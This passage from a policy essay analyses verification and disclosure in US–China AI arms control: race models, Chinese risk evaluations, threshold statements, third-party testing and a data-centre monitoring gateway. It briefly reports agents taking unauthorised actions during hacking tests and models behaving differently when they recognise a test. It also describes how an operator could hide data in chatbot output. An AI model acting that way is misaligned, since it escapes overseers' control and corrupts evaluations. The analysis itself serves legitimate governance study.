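They test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States could not be sure that the programmes had ended, and it invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The great powers did limit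 large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most American–Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself, and the two countries accepted inspections only in the rare cases when they seemed fairly safe.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The settings were therefore important, but the trade-off may not explain every failed negotiation in them. Not all rivals insist on strict checks. Vaynman argues in a later book that states which had relied on informal understandings sometimes sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge when domestic politics becomes uncertain.

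The theory fits the Chinese record rather well. China accepts hundreds of chemical inspections, mostly at civilian factories with few military secrets, but keeps foreigners away from its warheads. AI is more like the warheads. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian products and close to other secrets, and they cite cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. A frontier model meets most of these conditions. An inspector who studies a model closely may also learn how to build one, which is hardly a problem with warships.

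Data centres, like warships, are large, take a long time to build and show up in satellite photographs. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a limit on the size of data centres would be easier to agree on than a limit on what models can do, at least as far as checking is concerned. But such a limit would also fix the American lead in place, so Beijing would have other reasons to refuse.

### Would disclosure make a race safer?

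If Washington and Beijing published everything but agreed on no limits, knowing more about each other would not necessarily make them more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which such knowledge usually makes competitors less careful.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. This AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

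A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices that no team wants to change given what the others do. With two teams, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know:

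| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (1 at most) |
|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | µ ÷ 2e |
| Only its own capability | Its own capability ÷ (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | Its lead ÷ e |

The last row depends on whether the team that is behind would gain by overtaking. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of success, worth 0.3. If the laggard stays behind, it gets 0.5 when the leader succeeds, which happens 60% of the time. That is also worth 0.3, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it, so the leader stops at 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With a smaller lead, it would have to take more risk.

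A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, since it expects to need them. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning and no reason to think itself weak. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
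| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor the other team's. Compared with each team knowing only its own capabilities, publishing them raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the third, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters little. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the two teams are close, which remains fairly common.

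In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their version, the chance that a state wins depends on its lead and on "decisiveness", written m, which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead)), where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718

A lead matters more when the race is more decisive, which the model measures with m. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 30. The central result is that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the plotted case, with strong enmity and a µ of 1.44, the two are equally dangerous at an m of about 6. When m is lower, publishing capabilities makes the race safer.

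The two papers therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case of the later model where m is infinite and luck plays no part. When luck matters more, two evenly matched states gain little by cutting corners, so both become more careful. A weak state that knows only its own capability adjusts more slowly, because it still fears a stronger rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that it is at least as safe for states to know no capabilities, including their own, as for each to know only its own, but governments can hardly choose to know nothing about their own laboratories.

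Two Cold War cases offer some support. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, when it and the United States were close in capability, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. The missile gap, by contrast, grew out of private information and a large imagined Soviet lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are a weak test of it.

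Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures and researchers can predict what an extra month of work will bring. In 2023 the three researchers warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress has been much faster since, so publication may become dangerous sooner than they expected.

Both theoretical models suggest that states compete less recklessly if they know they are far apart, and more recklessly if they know they are close. The United States and China are far apart in computing power but close in AI model performance, so disclosing chip counts might calm the race, while exchanging test scores might intensify it. But Beijing has the most reason to hide its chip counts as long as American export controls last.

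States that are behind may not behave as calmly as this assumes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that such a state waits for a risky technology to become safer if hostility is moderate or the state is not very capable, and cuts corners if it is both hostile and close behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a game in which they could move faster by accepting a higher risk of losing their winnings, and those who fell behind made riskier choices. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in a game, but the result is a reason to doubt that publishing a large gap would calm the weaker side.

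Both race models also leave out agreements. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can each go fast or keep pace with safety research, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint can last because each company knows that the other will race too if it sees cheating. This threat weakens when companies hide their newest systems. If safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, a company that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Unless the danger is so great that neither company wants to race, they can sustain restraint only if each would detect the other's cheating soon enough.

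An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds that if news of a rival's decision to stop travels slowly enough, both companies may race until disaster. But faster news can also do harm when trust is moderate, because each company then prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Gan's model makes the strongest case for openness. In it, if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow down as if they had agreed to. Gan concedes that real companies publish late, keep some research private, and would also be sharing their findings with foreign rivals.

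Capability disclosure seems most useful to governments that have agreed to limits, and of doubtful value to those that are racing. Guest and Williams, who compared two race models, consider the effect on racing unclear and think ordinary national security is a stronger reason for caution. This weakens the case for demanding capability scores from Beijing now, while the governments have no limits to enforce. But they would probably need a way to share scores before a limit could work.

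### What outsiders can learn anyway

Outsiders can get some of the missing information without anyone's consent. Open-weight models are the best source, as American and British tests of Chinese models show. But these tests establish only a minimum for a developer's capabilities, because it may have stronger models it has not released. Moonshot had a model that was better at hacking than the Kimi K3.1 Pro it released, and outsiders know this only because the company said so.

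Public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) also cover closed models that customers can use. They are weaker evidence than open weights because a company may have trained its model on similar questions and the hosted version has filters that hide some dangerous skills. Satellite photographs allow only rough estimates of a data centre's computing power and do not show what the chips are used to train.

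Spies and intercepted messages can reveal undisclosed capabilities, but a government can seldom show such evidence without losing the source. A model's weights also fit on a few disks, so the kind of observation that lets a spy count warships in a harbour might reveal nothing about a model.

All these sources provide little information about three things. Unreleased models are the most important, because the strongest systems may run inside a laboratory for months before outsiders can test them. Military systems never appear on public benchmarks and may use released models in ways the models' developers have not seen. Laboratories also keep training methods and failed experiments private, including instructive failures.

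These sources help Washington more than Beijing, because most Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed. Beijing depends more on what American companies and testers choose to publish.

The table ranks the five costs by how far outside sources repair them, starting with the one they repair best.

| Cost | What outsiders can use | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Each side plans against its worst guess | Tests of open models, benchmarks, satellite estimates | A lot for Washington, less for Beijing |
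| Dangerous findings do not reach the other country | Company announcements and research papers | Somewhat, but often late and without the details |
| No reported danger level can trigger a limit | Tests of released models | Only for limits that apply after release |
| Legislators have no evidence | Published tests and photographs | A little, since these show strength and not restraint |
| Nobody can check compliance | Photographs of large sites, some intelligence | Very little, unless the limit is on buildings |

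Worst-case planning is the first problem to address because a rough figure is often enough to reduce it. A planner who knows that China's best open models trail US models by several months in hacking no longer has to assume there is no gap, or at least needs a reason to think China is hiding a much better model. Intelligence agencies will always suggest such reasons, so disclosure only partly solves the problem.

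Nondisclosure would only partly weaken an agreement on danger levels, depending on when the agreement required action. If it required governments to act against dangerous models already on sale, either side could test a model and invoke the clause on its own. But if it required companies to delay a release, outside evidence would come too late.

Legislators are slightly better off than compliance inspectors because they can use evidence about a rival's strength. A published test can persuade a committee that AI-enabled hacking is a real danger and that talks are worthwhile, though not that the talks have changed anything.

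Outside sources are least useful for checking compliance, because they detect things that exist, while most AI promises are about things a government will not do. A photograph can confirm that China has not built a data centre above an agreed size, but no photograph, benchmark or open model can confirm that a laboratory in either country has not trained a forbidden model on chips it already had.

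## Disclosing part of what a model can do

A government that refuses to publish test scores might still answer one question about a model, share the test but not the result, or let a machine confirm a single fact about a data centre. Each of these would give a rival less information than a score but more than a pledge. They would also be less of a departure from current practice than Chinese doctrine suggests, because Chinese institutions already publish results for some of the most dangerous AI capabilities.

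### Scores that Chinese institutions have published

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 American, Chinese and French models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The tests covered seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that copy themselves to other machines. The biology tests included WMDP-Biology, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to find a mistake inserted into a laboratory procedure, in each of 800 cases. In ProtocolQA, the model has to say how to fix an experiment that went wrong.

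| Test | Human experts | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI's o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Biology | 60.5% | 86.3% | 87.7% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | 20.9% | 45.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 79.0% | 76.9% | 64.8% |

The laboratory also published comparisons that made Chinese models look bad. In its simulated network attacks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7%, while DeepSeek-R1, the best open model, scored 13.3%. DeepSeek-V3 refused only 12.8% of 600 prompts about biological hazards, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6%.

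The laboratory then sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones, where red means that the developer should stop. It put none in the red zone, but for biological and chemical weapons it was "unable to rule out" that most belonged in the yellow zone.

These models are long out of date. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the same study, tested newer ones, including Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and Alibaba's closed Qwen3-max, for hacking, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It did not update the biology results.

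Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, provides more recent monitoring. Its platform tracks models from 15 developers for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia launched a second version in July 2026, and its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Companies' own disclosure is less consistent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

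China does not treat the dangerous capabilities of its released models as a state secret, even when they compare unfavorably with other models. But outsiders can test those models themselves, so Beijing gave up little by letting a laboratory publish test results. None of the results covers a model that its developer has kept private, and none is an official statement by the Chinese government.

### A yes-or-no answer about biological weapons

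Suppose the two governments agree to make a threshold statement about each new frontier model, disclosing only whether the model, with its safeguards removed, gives serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

The governments would first have to agree on what "serious help" means, including which test to use and what score would count. If it meant outperforming human experts, the answer for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 would have been "yes" on WMDP-Biology and "no" on the other two tests. All 18 models beat the experts on WMDP-Biology, including one from Alibaba small enough to run on a home computer, so an expert-level threshold on that test would not have distinguished between them.

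A "no" can also be wrong because the test is poor. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. They dispute the idea that making weapons requires hands-on skill that can't be learned from text, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

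We can use Heron, the invented model from the first section, to illustrate what a rival could infer. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Heron gives serious help. A good test flags 90% of dangerous models, a weak one flags 40%, and both wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones.

| What Heron's government does | Rival's new estimate, good test | Rival's new estimate, weak test |
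|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" | 79% | 63% |
| Answers "no" | 5% | 22% |
| Refuses, when every government refuses | 30% | 30% |
| Refuses, after the rival has answered | 55% | 42% |

Observers learn nothing from a refusal if every government refuses. But once a rival has answered "no" about its own model, a government whose model also tested clean has a good reason to say so, because observers will otherwise suspect it. The governments that still refuse are then mostly those with flagged models. The last row assumes that 20% of governments with a clean result and 80% of those with a flagged model refuse. If every government with a clean result answered, observers could treat a refusal as a "yes".

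Beijing's refusals would reveal nothing only if it refused every time, even when the answer would make it look good. If it answered "no" for three models and refused for the fourth, everybody would conclude that the answer for the fourth was "yes". That may be a reason for China to reject the whole arrangement at the start. As with pledges, a refusal would be weaker evidence if Washington believed that Beijing refuses on principle.

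Drafters could reduce the pressure by having both sides answer on the same day each year, so that neither goes first. They could also allow a third answer, "cannot rule it out", which is roughly what the Shanghai laboratory concluded. A government could use this answer to avoid saying "yes", so both answers should trigger the same precautions.

A "yes" should go only to the other government, because publishing it would tell terrorists which model to steal. A "no" can be public, and companies already publish such answers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one developer reported that its model "remains below the alert threshold" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

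Several answers together can reveal more than the drafters intended. With thresholds at 25, 50 and 75 points, three answers would reveal a model's score to within 25 points. If the first American "yes" came in March and the first Chinese one in September, each side could also estimate the gap between them at about six months. Using a single threshold and exchanging answers once a year would make estimates of both the score and the gap less precise.

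A government could easily cheat by telling its testers not to try very hard, or by having them test a weaker version of the model than the one the company sells. As with a regulator's assurance, outsiders could expose a false "no" about an open-weight model but not about a closed one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

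### Sharing the tests and keeping the results

Each government could describe how it tests models but keep all the results private, instead of answering a question about a model. Much of the information about testing methods is already published. The Shanghai laboratory ran its biology tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, with question sets that other researchers had published. The British institute keeps its own chemistry and biology questions private, so that developers cannot train on them, but publishes how models perform.

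Describing a method can still reveal what a model can do. Guest and Williams point out that if a company starts testing for a new danger, listeners may conclude that its models have become capable of it. They may conclude the same from a sudden increase in precautions, and explaining how a company audits a model might expose its design or training data. Both governments could avoid the first problem by testing every frontier model for the same fixed list of dangers, so that no test would suggest a new capability.

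A side could cheat by sharing old or easy tests and keeping the good ones. The recipients could run what they receive on open-weight models to see whether the tests find anything, but they would not know what the other side had held back.

A more serious objection, as with hacking tests, is that the questions can help someone build the capability they test for. Questions that distinguish a model that can rescue a failed virus culture from one that can't also show what the weaker model would need to learn.

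The reply is to share only methods that add much more to safety than to capability, such as Sheehan's example of one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. That would allow sharing tests of whether a model can evade its overseers, which Guest and Williams consider relatively safe. For tests of more dangerous skills, governments could instead discuss who runs them and what happens after a bad result. A single test can also be shared in part. The published version of WMDP leaves out the most sensitive material and keeps questions that only stand in for dangerous knowledge. This made the test safer to share but less useful, because every model soon passed it.

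Sorting will never be exact, since a method that improves an American model by 2% might improve a weaker one by more. The rule seems workable for tests of oversight and procedures, but private biology questions should not be shared abroad.

### The same tests in both countries

In parallel testing, both governments would run the same agreed tests on their own models and keep the scores to themselves. Sheehan uses "AI safety in parallel" for a broader version, in which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan does not expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who says Beijing takes a risk "very seriously". But a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the risk, and that is useful evidence, though not proof.

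Both testing offices could start by running the tests on the same open-weight model and comparing scores. If the American office found that the model solved 40 of 100 tasks and the Chinese office found that it solved 15, one of them would be testing badly. The comparison might embarrass an office, but it would reveal nothing about an unreleased model. After that, each side would report only that it had tested its own models and whether it had delayed any release as a result.

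Since both sides would know the questions, a dishonest developer could train its model to fail those particular ones. Each office should therefore add some private questions. But nobody abroad would see the scores, so a government could run every test properly and then ignore the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds an expertise-authority gap in both countries, so those who run the tests may not be able to stop this.

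### A tester in a third country

An outside laboratory could test models from both countries and send each government a one-word verdict. Dong (2026), a fellow at Tsinghua University, supports replicable third-party tests in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong writes that Beijing distrusts an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models because it cannot separate the system from those companies' interests, and that Washington gets little reassurance from a pledge that no outsider has checked.

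Chinese state media has also asked for outside checks, though of American companies. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that, before substantive talks, the United States must show that its companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The Center for American Progress thinks America already meets much of this demand, and notes that Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

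Giving the laboratory access to the model is difficult in practice. If the laboratory used the model over the internet, the developer would see every question and could secretly give the testers a safer version. If the developer sent the weights, they might be stolen from the laboratory. Export law is another obstacle, as shown by Washington's limits on foreign access to Mythos 5 and China's new AI export controls. It would be easier for the testers to work on a computer inside the developer's building and take out only the verdict.

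Britain comes closest to playing this role. In August 2026 its institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled hacking tests, according to Dong. But Britain is an American ally, and a country that both governments considered neutral might not have testers as good. Dong also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem for every kind of testing. Each update would also make the previous verdict out of date, so Dong wants continuous checks instead of a single certificate.

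### Proving one fact about a data centre

Some cryptographic methods let one party prove a claim about its private data without revealing the data. Lawfare explains that the party can run agreed code on the data and give the other party a result to check. In the strictest form, a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns only that the claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that when an AI computation relies on outside sources, there are limits on how short a reliable check can be, even without a privacy requirement.

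Several engineering groups are therefore working on hardware instead. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that records everything entering or leaving an AI data centre without letting an inspector read it. It relies on hashes, short strings of characters computed from data. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The scheme has seven steps:

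1. Guards and inspections ensure that the data centre has no link to the outside except certain known cables.
2. Engineers install the gateway on those cables.
3. The gateway removes hiding places from the traffic. It fills spare fields in each message with random numbers and sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that a cheat cannot signal through odd numbers or gaps. The operator and the inspector generate the random numbers together, each committing to a choice before seeing the other's.
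4. The gateway computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
5. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The inspector uses splitters to check that the operator has not altered the hashes.
6. The operator stores the original data.
7. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks them and reruns the declared work. The inspector learns whether the records were honest but does not see them.

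Because of the splitters, neither side has to trust a chip that the other supplied. The inspector also needs few checks. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. But the inspector could probably estimate how busy the data centre is from the number of hashes, which Beijing might not like.

The biggest loophole is that a cheating operator could hide information in a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot chooses its words partly at random. Even with the best current checks, about 0.1 bits of hidden information could get through with each token (a word or piece of a word). At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. By faking hardware failures, an operator could leak only about 1,000 bits a day. Making the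 computation exactly repeatable would shrink the main loophole, and DeepSeek has already released software that does much of this.

The gateway cannot detect a secret second data centre or forbidden work whose results never leave the building. It also does not settle which work an agreement should forbid.

As of 2026, the gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion bits a second. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Two companies have started on related hardware, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips, and Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes both the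 failures and the successes. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* judged in 2025 that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that publishing such work could also give evaders a guide.

These methods could support a threshold statement. Amodo, for instance, hopes to prove that the model running on specific chips is the one that passed a set of tests. This would stop a company from testing one model and selling another, but it would not show that the tests were good.

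*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats oversight, mathematical proofs and monitoring equipment as complementary. It says the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies sent a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter did not specify how pacing would work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed. Pacing in this sense requires someone to say when a model reaches that level, so it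 needs at least a threshold statement.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Suppose the best American model scores 90 on an agreed scale, the best Chinese one scores 70, and both gain 10 points a year. Halving both countries' rate of progress would keep the gap at 20 points, while stopping both at 100 would let China catch up in three years. China would therefore have more reason to accept a ceiling than a speed limit, but the United States would have more reason to refuse the ceiling.

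Lifland and colleagues would start with American rules, arguing that slower American progress would also slow China because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy. The Center for American Progress would instead start with a joint working group to explore an idea from the Chinese state media post, "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. That is probably the most promising Chinese language on the subject, but it comes from a social media account, not a ministry.

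### Exchange before red lines

MacCarthy and Schonander want officials and technical experts to exchange testing methods regularly, with neither side trading concessions, before the two countries negotiate limits. They suggest the Lima pledge as a model because neither president made his commitment in exchange for the other's. Red lines and restrictions on releases might follow, but only after the exchanges have restored a minimum of trust.

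They disagree with two other American specialists. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could soon define red lines for AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and model theft.

Dong objects to putting trust first. Cold War governments used satellites, seismic monitors and inspections because they did not trust each other, and Dong wants scientists to build equivalent tools for AI while political trust is still scarce.

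Exchange is the better starting point for tests, because a red line on biological weapons is meaningless until both governments use the same test for "serious help". But verification equipment will take years to build, and models change within months. If engineers wait for diplomats to restore trust, the governments could agree on a red line long before anyone can check compliance with it. The American think tank IFP recommends using the bilateral dialogue to draft guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities while preparing ways to verify them.
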